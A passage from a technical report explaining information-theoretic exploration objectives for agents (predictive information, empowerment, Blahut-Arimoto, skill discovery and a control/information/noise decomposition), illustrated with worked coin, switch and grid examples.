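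To calculate the time-local version for a robot, Martius and colleagues use a learned model that predicts the next sensor values from the current ones. They treat its prediction errors as noise and follow how these errors spread through the window. If the errors are small and normally distributed, then in bits

I^τ = ½ log₂ (|Σ| / |D|)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the accumulated deviations from the model's prediction, D is the covariance matrix of the latest errors, and the vertical bars denote determinants. If the errors have another distribution, the formula is an approximation. Martius and colleagues say the formula can also be read as a new objective that measures variability by covariances instead of entropies.

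The formula is easiest to interpret for a single sensor. Let L be the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one step, and suppose the noise has the same variance throughout. With a window of two steps, the formula becomes

I^τ = ½ log₂ (1 + L²)

The variance of the noise cancels, so the value increases if the robot becomes more sensitive but not if the sensor becomes noisier. The value is zero if each deviation disappears at once (L = 0), 0.5 bits if it persists unchanged (L = 1), and 1.16 bits if it doubles (L = 2). The learning rule therefore pushes the controller to amplify small deviations, which could make a linear system unstable. With an infinitely long window, the value already grows without limit as L approaches 1.

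Martius and colleagues don't need a random number generator to make the robot explore. The robot and the learning rule together form a deterministic system, in which the body and the environment determine which deviations grow. They argue that this reduces the space the robot must search, because the robot explores movements its body makes possible instead of arbitrary combinations of motor commands.

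Martius and colleagues tested the method in realistic physical simulations, giving it no initial knowledge of the robot. Parts of a physically connected system began to cooperate although each had its own controller. A humanoid robot with a single controller developed a wide variety of behaviour that depended on its body and surroundings. It moved through a series of low-dimensional patterns that together covered more and more of the possible behaviour. Martius and colleagues suggest that these patterns could replace random exploration in reinforcement learning and presumably speed up learning considerably.

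Other experiments support the finding about cooperation. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) used robot chains of different lengths, in which each segment had its own controller and could not communicate with the others. Maximising predictive information separately for each wheel made the robots move in a more coordinated way. Martius and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the predictive information of a single wheel's sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the chain to navigate. This is possible because the segments are physically connected, so a wheel's future movement depends on what the other segments do.

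Martius and colleagues expect a robot that maximises predictive information to operate "somewhere between order and chaos". A later simulation shows that whether this happens depends on the system's dynamics. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), Chen and Prokopenko treated each spin in a 50 × 50 grid as an agent that senses how well it agrees with its four neighbours and then flips or stays the same. They varied how strongly neighbours influence each other and used two standard rules for the probability of a flip. With the Glauber rule, predictive information was highest near the critical point, where the grid changes from disorder to order. With the Metropolis rule, it was highest as the influence between neighbours approached zero.

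The flipping rules explain the second result. When neighbours have almost no influence, a selected spin nearly always flips under the Metropolis rule, turning agreement with its neighbours into equal disagreement. The spin's sensory input varies because its neighbours are random, but the next input is almost certain given the current one. Under the Glauber rule, the spin flips only half the time, so the next input is harder to predict. High predictive information can therefore come from a simple mechanical regularity in a disordered system.

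### The influence of the policy

The robots and spins differ from Biehl and colleagues' agent in one important respect. M_PI evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a robot's controller chooses actions in response to its sensors. Chen and Prokopenko write the objective for such an agent as a choice of policy π, a rule that maps sensor values to actions:

π\* = argmax_π I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ)

A policy that responds to observations can create predictive information that no fixed sequence of actions can. Suppose an agent has a fair coin, a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and knows which is which. It tosses the fair coin first, then the two-headed coin if it saw heads or the two-tailed coin if it saw tails. The second result always matches the first, so the predictive information is 1 bit, although the agent has nothing to learn about the coins and the coins have no memory. Every fixed sequence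 of two tosses gives zero. The agent's choice of the second coin carries information from the first result to the second, which also breaks the independence that the bound requires.

Predictive information depends on what the agent actually does. Empowerment instead measures the most influence the agent could have, across all the ways it could choose its actions. A robot that stands still in an open room may have high empowerment, but if its sensor values never change, its predictive information is zero.

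Susanne Still and Doina Precup proposed a variant in 2012 that also takes account of how complicated the policy is. For an agent that observes the state X directly, and leaving out the term for external reward, their objective is

I(X,A;X′) − λ · I(A;X)

where X′ is the next state. The first term is the information that the current state and action together carry about the next state. The second is the complexity of the policy, measured by how much the action depends on the state, and λ sets its cost. If we hold the distribution of current states fixed, the best policy has the form

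π(a | x) ∝ p(a) · 2^(D(x,a)/λ), with D(x,a) = KL[p(X′ | x, a) ‖ p(X′)]

where p(a) is the overall frequency of action a. The agent prefers actions whose results differ most from the average result. As λ approaches zero, it always takes the action with the highest D, so the preference for informative actions doesn't depend on randomness in the policy.

In the three-coin example, the agent no longer has a reason to copy the first result. Copying gives 1 bit of predictive power but costs λ, because the choice of coin depends on what the agent saw. Choosing between the two-headed and two-tailed coins at random also gives 1 bit, since the action determines the result, and its complexity is zero. The chain rule shows why the two objectives disagree:

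I(X,A;X′) = I(X;X′) + I(A;X′ | X)

The first part is one-step predictive information, which here comes only from copying. The second is how much the agent's actions influence the next state when it follows its policy.

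## Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its next actions and a later observation. With A for a sequence of n actions, Oₙ for the observation after the last of them, and b for the agent's current belief, n-step empowerment is

Empₙ(b) = max I(A;Oₙ | b), over all distributions p(a)

In communication theory, a maximum of this kind is a channel capacity, the most bits per use that a sender can reliably transmit through a noisy channel. Here the agent is the sender, its actions are the input, and the later observation is the output. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that capacity describes many repeated uses. An empowerment of 0.3 bits means that the agent could send about 300 bits in 1,000 attempts from the same situation, but it doesn't guarantee that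 the agent controls anything in a single attempt.

An agent that holds a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and knows which is which, has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. If it holds only a fair coin, its empowerment is zero, although its observations can be just as varied.

### Counting reachable observations

In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the observation, so H(Oₙ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Oₙ). This entropy is highest when all reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those observations.

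Suppose a robot moves on a tiled floor. At each step it can go up, down, left or right, or stay, and it sees which tile it is on. Away from the walls it can reach 5 tiles in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. In two steps, far enough from the walls, it has 25 action sequences but only 13 reachable tiles, so its two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. If it picked the 25 sequences equally often, the mutual information between the sequence and the final tile would be only 3.54 bits, because five sequences lead back to the starting tile and only one leads to each of the four tiles two steps away in a straight line.

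An agent in the dark room from the earlier section has zero empowerment if nothing it does changes what it sees. A working light switch would raise its empowerment to 1 bit, even if the agent never used it.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

If actions have random results, empowerment can't be found by counting outcomes. Suppose the agent can toss either a fair coin or a two-headed one and knows which is which. If it picks each half the time, the mutual information between its choice and the result is 0.311 bits. This equals the information gain from the first toss of the drawn coin, because the probabilities are the same even though the agent now chooses the coin. Empowerment is the mutual information at the best proportions, which the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds as follows.

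1. Start with equal probabilities p(a) and compute the average prediction p(o) = Σ p(a) · q(o | a).
2. For each action sequence, compute D(a) = KL[q(O | a) ‖ p(O)], which measures how much its result differs from the average.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2^D(a), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and recompute the average prediction. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

In the example, D is 0.208 bits for the fair coin and 0.415 bits for the two-headed one, so the first round lowers the probability of the fair coin from 0.5 to 0.464. Over further rounds, this probability converges to 0.4, where D is 0.322 bits for both coins, which is the empowerment. The algorithm can't get stuck at a worse solution, because mutual information is a concave function of p(a).

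Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that empowerment is the radius of the set of futures the agent can bring about, measured in KL divergence. The centre is the average prediction, and the equal values of D mean that every behaviour in the best mixture lies at the same distance from it. They take this as a precise version of an older conjecture that highly empowered states are central. In one of their grids, a key opened further areas. An agent that sought empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the room, because without the key the middle was not central in this sense.

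### Scoring actions by where they lead

An agent can't use Empₙ(b) directly to choose an action, because the formula describes the agent's present situation. Biehl and colleagues therefore divide the future into two parts. The agent scores k actions, a, by the empowerment it would have after them, which depends on m further actions, A′:

M_emp(a) = max I(A′;Oₖ₊ₘ | a, h), over all distributions p(a′)

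To score k actions by m-step empowerment, the model has to predict k + m steps. Suppose the robot stands between a large hall and a closet where it could only stay or step back out. To score a single move by one-step empowerment, it predicts two steps ahead. It scores the closet at 1 bit and the hall at 2.32 bits, without counting anything it would see on the way in, so it goes to the hall.

The robot may never take any of the further actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the best distribution as a way to score a state, not a prediction of what anyone will do there. After moving, the robot scores its options again, and it may stay in the middle of the hall permanently.

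M_emp conditions on the past and on a, but not on what the agent will observe while carrying out a, so it can undervalue an action. Suppose a door leads at random into one of two rooms, each with a left and a right button. In one room, the left button turns a lamp on and the right button turns it off; in the other, the buttons are swapped. The agent sees which room it has entered, but its last observation shows only the lamp. Once inside, it has 1 bit of empowerment in either room. However, M_emp is zero for going through the door, because each button turns the lamp on half the time when averaged over the two rooms.

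### Why empowerment is costly to compute

Information gain, predictive information and expected free energy are all computed for a given sequence of actions. Empowerment requires a probability distribution over actions, because a fixed action carries no information. The generative model doesn't assign probabilities to future actions, so the objective must include a distribution over them, which the agent then optimises. The agent must repeat this optimisation for every action sequence a it scores.

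Empowerment also lacks the Bellman recursion that makes long horizons practical for other objectives. That recursion computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, as in the closed-loop formulas of the earlier sections. For the robot on the open floor, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere nearby, but two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits, not 4.64, because different routes end on the same tile. The one-step values don't reflect this overlap. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, therefore list every n-step action sequence and run Blahut-Arimoto separately for each combination of state and belief. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences for n = 5 and almost ten million for n = 10.

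A recursion does become available one level up. If the agent has already computed the empowerment of each state, it can treat that number as an ordinary reward and plan a route through highly empowered states:

V(x) = Empₙ(x) + γ · maxₐ E[V(X′)]

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. This is the policy that *The Geometry of Empowerment* studies.

### Potential and realised empowerment

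The definition concerns what an agent could do, whatever its actual policy π. Belikov calls the mutual information under π, I_π(A;X′ | x), on-policy empowerment. It can't exceed the capacity, and its average over the states the agent visits is the term I(A;X′ | X) from Still and Precup's objective in the previous section. Ji and colleagues call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and illustrate them with a hiker who can either climb to a peak and stay there, with many trails to choose from, or set off down one of them.

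On-policy empowerment can be zero even when potential empowerment is at its maximum. A robot that always stays in the middle of the hall has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits but an on-policy empowerment of zero, because it always takes the same action. Belikov notes that potential empowerment depends only on the state, the environment and the available actions. A policy can't increase it for a given state and can only move the agent to a state where it is higher.

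### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues' original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions in advance. Such an agent, standing in front of the door with the two rooms behind it, has zero two-step empowerment over the lamp, but an agent that can look at the room before pressing a button has 1 bit. To measure the second agent's empowerment, we replace the choice of an action sequence with the choice of a whole policy.

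*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses another closed-loop form, which also counts the observations along the way. It maximises the directed information from actions to observations:

I(A → O) = Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁,…,Oₜ₋₁)

Each term counts only the influence of actions up to that moment, so the formula does not count an action that responds to an observation as a cause of it.

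This version restores the missing recursion when the agent sees the state itself. Each term then reduces to the influence of the latest action on the next state, so the maximum obeys

V(x) = max over p(a) of { I(A;X′ | x) + E[V(X′)] }

For two steps on the open floor, the total is 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 25. The robot sees the tile it reaches after the first step as well as the final one, so all 25 action sequences count as different. The lower value of 3.70 bits came from ignoring the first tile.

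### Empowerment under beliefs and under the true dynamics

Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment using the true dynamics. Empowerment calculated from the agent's model can be higher or lower. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its true empowerment is 1 bit, but its empowerment under its own beliefs is zero because, as far as it knows, each button is equally likely to do either. Pressing either button would raise the believed value to 1 bit. If the buttons were disconnected but the agent was sure that they worked, the true value would be zero and the believed value 1 bit.

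Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate the believed version by projecting a belief about hidden states forward without using any observations in between. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure agency by the capacity between actions and anticipated observations. They alter a T-maze agent's generative model and report that empowerment distinguishes versions with zero, intermediate and high agency. But if this capacity comes from the agent's own model, it measures the influence the agent expects to have, and the agent with disconnected buttons would score as highly as one whose buttons worked.

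### A lower bound from guessing the action

Blahut-Arimoto needs the probability of every observation for every action sequence, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. A bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003 avoids this. We start from the mutual information for a given p(a), leaving out b:

I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A | O) = E[log₂ p(a | o) − log₂ p(a)]

The agent knows p(a), because it chooses its own actions. It doesn't know p(a | o), the probability that a particular action led to the observation. We therefore replace it with a learned guess d(a | o), the decoder. Adding and subtracting log₂ d(a | o) gives

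I(A;O) = E[log₂ d(a | o) − log₂ p(a)] + E KL[p(A | o) ‖ d(A | o)]

The divergence can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(A;O) ≥ E[log₂ d(a | o) − log₂ p(a)]

The gap between the bound and the true value has the same form as the gap in variational free energy, a divergence between an exact posterior and an approximation. In the example with the fair and the two-headed coin, each chosen half the time, suppose the decoder assigns the fair coin a probability of 1 after tails and ½ after heads. The bound is then 0.25 bits, while the true value is 0.311 bits. The gap closes if the decoder learns to assign the fair coin a probability of ⅓ after heads.

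Belikov argues that guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the observation. In a grid, only one action takes the agent from a cell to a given neighbour, but the agent could move from any cell to several others. A simple network that predicts the next state tends to place its prediction somewhere between those cells, where the agent never goes.

For a decoder to estimate empowerment and not just on-policy influence, the agent also has to improve p(a). Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende did this with neural networks in 2015, in a method that Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, describe and test. A decoder learns to recover the whole action sequence from the first and last states. For a fixed decoder, the best distribution over sequences is

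p(a) ∝ 2^E[log₂ d(a | o)]

where the average is over the observations that a might produce. If the decoder is exact, this is the same update as step 3 of Blahut-Arimoto, so the method is a learned version of that algorithm. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is too expensive to compute, so a further network estimates it, and that estimate supplies the value of the empowerment.

### From action sequences to skills

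A sequence of 100 motor commands is hard to recover from its result, and a robot that can't react to a stumble has little control over where it ends up. Skill discovery replaces the sequence with a label z, which selects one of many reactive policies, or skills. With p(z) fixed, the same bound becomes

I(Z;O) ≥ E[log₂ d(z | o) − log₂ p(z)]

The decoder is now a classifier that predicts the skill from the outcome. Its confidence is the reward for the skills, so they learn to produce outcomes that are easy to tell apart. If the agent has eight skills that the classifier never confuses, the bound is 3 bits, the same as for eight reachable observations in a deterministic world.

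Most skill discovery methods train the agent from a fixed starting state, so it learns to maximise realised influence from that state but never learns to look for a better one. *Scaling Empowered Agents* introduces SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), which has one policy for finding better states and another for carrying out skills. The first, called the potential policy, moves the agent for 100 steps at the start of each episode. The agent then follows a random skill for the rest of the episode. SEE estimates a state's empowerment as the average value of eight random skills from that state, and the potential policy receives this estimate as its reward.

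### Results at larger scale

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. The agent observes 1,345 numbers and chooses from 17 actions. Without any external reward, it unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method they cite. It collected wood, built a crafting table and made tools, and early in training it also learned to enclose itself in a shelter of plants and tables when enemies were nearby. An agent rewarded only for surviving didn't learn the more complex crafting.

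They also used two simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball, and a gripper with three cubes.

| Task | What empowerment covers | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 state variables | Centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | The ball | Kick it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the three cubes | Behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |

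Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable and mostly left the ant in place. LatentGCE, a 2020 method that learns a simplified model of the dynamics, also failed to move the ant, and its agent reached the ball only inconsistently. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, which may explain part of the difference.

The Craftax scores, 7 to 8 achievements against 5.5, are less direct evidence for the method than they seem. Ji and colleagues give the training budget as one billion steps in the text and two billion in the table of settings. Neither figure includes the simulation used to train the classifier, which adds 0.9 steps for every step counted. Achievements are also a poor measure of empowerment, since a version with a simpler skill reward unlocked more than nine even though its values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment.

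The estimate used in the robot tasks is looser than the theory. The classifier also uses information that the starting state gives about the skill, which doesn't count as influence. The proof that training improves the bound assumes a perfect classifier, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold in practice.

### The choice of horizon

The number of steps n can determine what the agent prefers. Suppose the tiled floor is 5 × 5. With n = 1, the nine tiles away from the walls are all equally good. With n = 2, the centre is best. With n = 8, the robot can reach every tile from anywhere, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits wherever it stands and it has no reason to move. A horizon can also be too short. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote placed two food sources eight moves apart but were limited to n = 5, so an agent at one source couldn't take the other into account.

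One reply is to replace the fixed horizon with a random one. In both papers by Ji and colleagues, the future observation comes after a random number of steps, so nearby and distant futures all count to some degree. But the designer still has to choose the average number of steps. In one grid in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half of the room when the average was about one step, and in the doorway between the halves when it was about 19. Treating empowerment as a reward to collect over time also helps, since the agent can then travel to a good state more than n steps away. It doesn't help in the small room with n = 8, where every state has the same empowerment.

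We can also accept the dependence and treat the horizon as part of the agent's description, like its body. An insect and a person in the same room have different options because they act on different timescales. This is reasonable for an animal, whose timescale we can study, but it gives a robot designer no rule for choosing n.

### The choice of sensor

Empowerment also depends on what counts as an observation. In the ant's arena, the agent went to the centre when all 42 variables counted and to the ball when only the ball's position did. In Craftax, Ji and colleagues used only the 12 variables that describe the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because a skill for losing health would otherwise count as control.

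With continuous observations the problem is worse. A sensor without noise can distinguish infinitely many positions of a fingertip, so even a tiny twitch can carry unlimited information. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles both problems explicitly. A matrix selects the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control, and added noise keeps the capacity finite. For a single quantity that the agent can vary with variance P, and noise of variance σ², the capacity is

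½ · log₂(1 + P/σ²)

If P is much larger than σ², halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about 1 bit. The absolute level of empowerment therefore depends partly on how much noise the designer chose. SEE adds noise to the classifier's input in the robot tasks for the same reason.

Klyubin and colleagues reply that this dependence is intended, since influence that an agent can never perceive is of no use to it. Evolution has already determined an organism's sensors. But a designer who narrows the 42 variables down to the ball's position supplies a goal, much as the preferences c(o) do in expected free energy, though the designer doesn't specify where the ball should go.

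The choice would matter less if empowerment reliably prepared an agent for any later task. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this for a finite number of states. If each state receives a random reward and the agent then picks its best skill, the expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states, in nats. The proof assumes the rewards favour no state in advance, and the bound doesn't guarantee that a more empowered state is a better starting point.

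A small example of the kind they describe shows why. From one state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From another, it can aim at any of three, hitting its target 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and 0.66 bits in the second. But if each outcome's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected reward of the best choice is 0.56 in the first state and 0.59 in the second, because the third option raises it by more than the imperfect control lowers it.

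## One decomposition of uncertainty that connects the objectives

Before an agent acts, it may be unsure what it will observe for three reasons. It may not have settled on an action, it may not know enough about the world, and the observation itself may be partly random. The chain rule for mutual information separates these contributions exactly:

H(O) = I(O;A) + I(O;X,Θ | A) + H(O | A,X,Θ)

The first term measures control, the second information about the world, and the third noise.

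The definition of mutual information gives H(O) = I(O;A,X,Θ) + H(O | A,X,Θ). The chain rule then splits I(O;A,X,Θ) into the information about O that A provides and the information that X and Θ add once the action is known. Every term is conditional on the record h, which the formulas omit. As with empowerment, A needs a probability distribution p(a).

The table applies the identity to single coin tosses, with values in bits. The observation is the face of the coin, so the coin's type Θ is the only hidden quantity. When the agent has two coins, it picks each half the time. The drawn coin is again equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

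| What the agent tosses | H(O) | Control | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-headed or a two-tailed coin, at its own choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin, two-headed or two-tailed, type unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A two-tailed coin or the drawn coin, at its own choice | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.156 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows heads has a probability of ½, so the entropy alone can't distinguish them.

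The identity is elementary, and its parts appear in the literature under several names. The synthesis below, which uses the identity to relate the four objectives, is original to this report.

### Where each objective falls

| Objective | Its part of the identity |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | I(O;A), at its maximum over p(a) |
| Information gain about parameters | I(O;Θ \| a), the parameter part of the second term |
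| Expected free energy with flat preferences | I(O;X,Θ \| a), the whole second term, with the sign reversed |
| Expected free energy with the risk term deleted | H(O \| X,Θ,a), the noise, which the agent minimises |
| Entropy seeking (the Shannon agent) | H(O \| a), the sum of the second and third terms |

In every row except the first, the action a is fixed, so the control term is zero and the other two terms add up to the whole entropy.

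Ignorance and noise lower empowerment in the same way. Belikov writes on-policy empowerment as the entropy of the next state minus its entropy given the action, so it increases with the variety of outcomes and decreases with their unpredictability given the action. The penalty for unpredictability, H(O | A), is the sum of the second and third terms. An agent that doesn't know what its actions do therefore loses as much empowerment as one whose actions have random effects, although only the first can reduce the penalty by learning. The same mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A | O), and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) uses this form to describe empowerment as keeping actions varied but reliably tied to observations.

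The second term splits into a part for states and a part for parameters, in either order:

I(O;X,Θ | a) = I(O;Θ | a) + I(O;X | Θ,a) = I(O;X | a) + I(O;Θ | X,a)

A knowledge-seeking agent takes the first part of the first version. Expected free energy uses the second version, whose parts are salience and novelty.

Predictive information doesn't appear in the table because it divides the entropy by earlier observations instead. For a later observation O₂ and a fixed action sequence,

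H(O₂ | a) = I(O₁;O₂ | a) + H(O₂ | O₁,a)

On the second toss of the drawn coin, the three-part identity divides 0.811 bits into 0.311 of information and 0.5 of noise. Predictive information divides the same 0.811 bits into 0.074 that the first toss predicts and 0.737 that it doesn't. The two divisions are related. In the generative model, O₂ depends only on its own hidden states and on Θ, so O₁ has nothing to add once these are known, and

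I(O₁;O₂ | a) ≤ I(O₂;X,Θ | a)

This extends the earlier parameter-information bound, which failed when hidden states carried memory. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) calls empowerment similar to predictive information. The two have the same form, except that empowerment uses the action where predictive information uses the earlier observation. But because they condition the entropy on different variables, either can be zero while the other is large.

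The placement is exact for a single step, but over several steps the objectives usually depend on different observations. Information gain is calculated from every observation the agent will make, while empowerment in its original form uses only the last one.

### The published form for a fixed action

For a fixed action and no hidden states, the identity is well known in active learning, where a program chooses which data to ask for. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write the information gain of a query as

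I(O;Θ | a) = H(O | a) − H(O | Θ,a)

The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the best query is one where each hypothesis makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. This form needs only the current posterior, whereas calculating the gain from entropies of Θ would require 200 new posteriors for 100 yes-or-no questions.

Houlsby and colleagues also discuss maximum entropy sampling, which keeps only H(O | a). This works if every query is equally noisy, because the omitted term is then constant. Otherwise the method can keep choosing queries whose answers are close to random, just as the Shannon agent keeps watching static.

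The border between information and noise depends on what the designer wants the agent to learn. Houlsby and colleagues divide the parameters into those of interest, Θ⁺, and nuisance parameters, Θ⁻. The chain rule gives

I(O;Θ⁺,Θ⁻ | a) = I(O;Θ⁺ | a) + I(O;Θ⁻ | Θ⁺,a)

An agent that values only the first part treats the second as noise, but can still use the nuisance parameters in its predictions.

### How much control knowledge can add

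We now average the agent's predictions over the hidden states, which leaves the probabilities q(o | a, θ). The chain rule gives I(O;A,Θ) in two ways:

I(O;A) + I(O;Θ | A) = I(O;Θ) + I(O;A | Θ)

Rearranging this, and using the symmetry of mutual information, gives

I(A;O | Θ) − I(A;O) = I(Θ;O | A) − I(Θ;O)

The left side is the control the agent would gain by knowing Θ if it kept the same p(a). On the right, I(Θ;O | A) is the expected information gain from acting. The subtracted term is what the observation would reveal about Θ to somebody who didn't know which action the agent had taken. This term is never negative, so

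I(A;O | Θ) − I(A;O) ≤ I(Θ;O | A)

For a fixed action distribution, knowing the parameters raises control by at most the information gain of acting.

The algebra holds for any three variables, but its interpretation requires A to be independent of Θ. An agent that doesn't know Θ meets this condition because it can base its choice only on its record. Independence also guarantees that the left side isn't negative. Since I(A;Θ) is then zero, I(A;O | Θ) equals I(A;O,Θ), which is at least I(A;O) because adding Θ to O can't reduce the information about A. The same argument applies to a hidden state that already exists when the agent acts, but not to later states, which the action may change.

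Suppose a switch controls a lamp. If the switch works, "up" turns the lamp on and "down" turns it off. If it is broken, the lamp is always off. The agent considers the two cases equally likely and chooses "up" half the time.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Control if the agent knows whether the switch works, I(A;O \| Θ) | 0.5 |
| Control if it doesn't know, I(A;O) | 0.311 |
| Information gain from acting, I(Θ;O \| A) | 0.5 |
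| Information from the lamp alone, I(Θ;O) | 0.311 |

Both differences are 0.189 bits. The increase in control is well below the information gain of 0.5 bits because even somebody who hadn't seen the agent's action could learn something from the lamp, which can be on only if the switch works.

Radio engineers use the same identity. *On the Achievable Rate of Stationary Rayleigh Flat-Fading Channels with Gaussian Inputs* (2011) considers a signal whose strength varies on the way to the receiver. The transmitted symbols correspond to A, the changing strength to Θ and the received signal to O. The paper states the identity for rates per symbol over long transmissions and describes the difference as a penalty for uncertainty about the channel. *On the Sensitivity of Continuous-Time Noncoherent Fading Channel Capacity* (2011) uses the inequality as a standard lower bound on what a sender can transmit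 when the channel is unknown. An agent knows its own actions, so it gains the full I(Θ;O | A), while a receiver that doesn't know the message in advance gets only I(Θ;O) about the channel from the signal.

### Expected empowerment and the averaged belief

Empowerment allows the agent to choose p(a), and the best choice may change once it knows Θ. Let Emp(θ) be the empowerment of an agent that knows Θ = θ, and Emp(b) the empowerment under its present belief b, which averages the predictions over Θ. Let p\* be the best action distribution under b, and let I\* denote mutual information calculated with it. Then

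Emp(b) = I\*(A;O) ≤ I\*(A;O | Θ) = Σ q(θ) · I\*(A;O | θ) ≤ Σ q(θ) · Emp(θ)

The first inequality is the result above, that knowing Θ can't reduce control under a fixed p(a). Equivalently, mutual information is convex in the channel, so the mutual information of a mixture of channels is at most the average of their separate values. The second inequality holds because p\* may not be the best distribution for each θ. Expected empowerment with Θ known is therefore at least as high as empowerment under the averaged belief. *Universal communication part II* (2012) proves this for communication channels by the same argument.

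The result also covers evidence that only partly reveals Θ. The agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it could hold after a test, so if the test leaves the situation otherwise unchanged,

E_o Emp(b′) ≥ Emp(b)

where b′ is the belief after the result o. The guarantee is only for the average. For the switch that may be broken, the probabilities are those of the earlier choice between a fair and a two-headed coin, so the agent's empowerment is 0.322 bits. If it tries "up", it finds out whether the switch works, and its expected empowerment rises to 0.5 bits. But half the time it learns that the switch is broken, and its empowerment falls to zero.

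*Universal communication part II* adds a bound in the other direction, under which not knowing the channel reduces capacity by at most H(Θ). The proof is correct for the case it uses, where all channels share one input distribution, but the bound can fail if each channel has its own best distribution, as the following counterexample shows.

A panel has eight buttons and four lamps, and each press lights one lamp. In one wiring, buttons 1 to 4 each light a different lamp, while buttons 5 to 8 light a lamp at random. In the other wiring, the two groups of buttons swap roles. An agent that knows the wiring uses only the four reliable buttons and has an empowerment of 2 bits. If an agent considers both wirings equally likely, the probability it assigns to each button lighting its own lamp is ⅝, and its empowerment is 0.451 bits. The difference of 1.549 bits is larger than the agent's uncertainty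 about the wiring, H(Θ), which is 1 bit.

If the agent pressed all eight buttons equally often in both cases, knowing the wiring would raise its control by 0.549 bits, which equals the information gain of a press. The remaining 1 bit comes from no longer pressing the random buttons. Information gain therefore bounds the increase in control under a fixed p(a), but not the difference between two levels of empowerment.

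### A switch that may be reversed

Suppose now that the switch certainly controls the lamp, but its wiring is either normal or reversed, with equal probability. "Up" turns the lamp on if the wiring is normal and off if it is reversed. An agent that hasn't tried the switch has an empowerment of 0 bits, like the agent in the previous section that didn't know which of two buttons turned a lamp on.

Testing either position fully reveals the wiring, so the information gain is 1 bit, and afterwards the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. The entropy of the next observation is 1 bit both before and after the test, but the test moves that bit from the second term of the three-part identity to the first.

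The bound holds with equality here if the agent chooses both positions equally often. Someone who sees only the lamp then learns nothing about the wiring, so I(Θ;O) is zero. If the agent always chooses "up" instead, the information gain is still 1 bit, but the lamp alone now reveals the wiring. Both sides of the identity are then zero, because an agent that always does the same thing exercises no control, even with perfect knowledge.

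The next table also includes a less reliable switch, where the lamp does the opposite of what the wiring specifies 10% of the time. In every row, choosing the two positions equally often maximizes control, so the control column also gives the empowerment. All values are in bits.

| Situation | Control | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch, wiring unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable switch, normal wiring 90% probable | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
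| Reliable switch, after one test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable switch, wiring unknown | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Unreliable switch, after one test | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| Unreliable switch, wiring known | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |

With the unreliable switch, knowing the wiring for certain would raise control by 0.531 bits, which is also the information gain from one test. One test raises control by 0.320 bits, because it leaves the agent only 90% sure of the wiring. Further tests gradually add the remaining 0.211 bits of control, but they can't reduce the switch's noise.

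### Whether empowerment gives a reason to explore

An agent that maximises empowerment may still have no reason to test the switch. As with the door to the two rooms in the previous section, M_emp averages over what the agent will see along the way, so the test has a value of zero. If the agent instead calculates its empowerment for each possible result and then takes the average, the test has a value of 1 bit.

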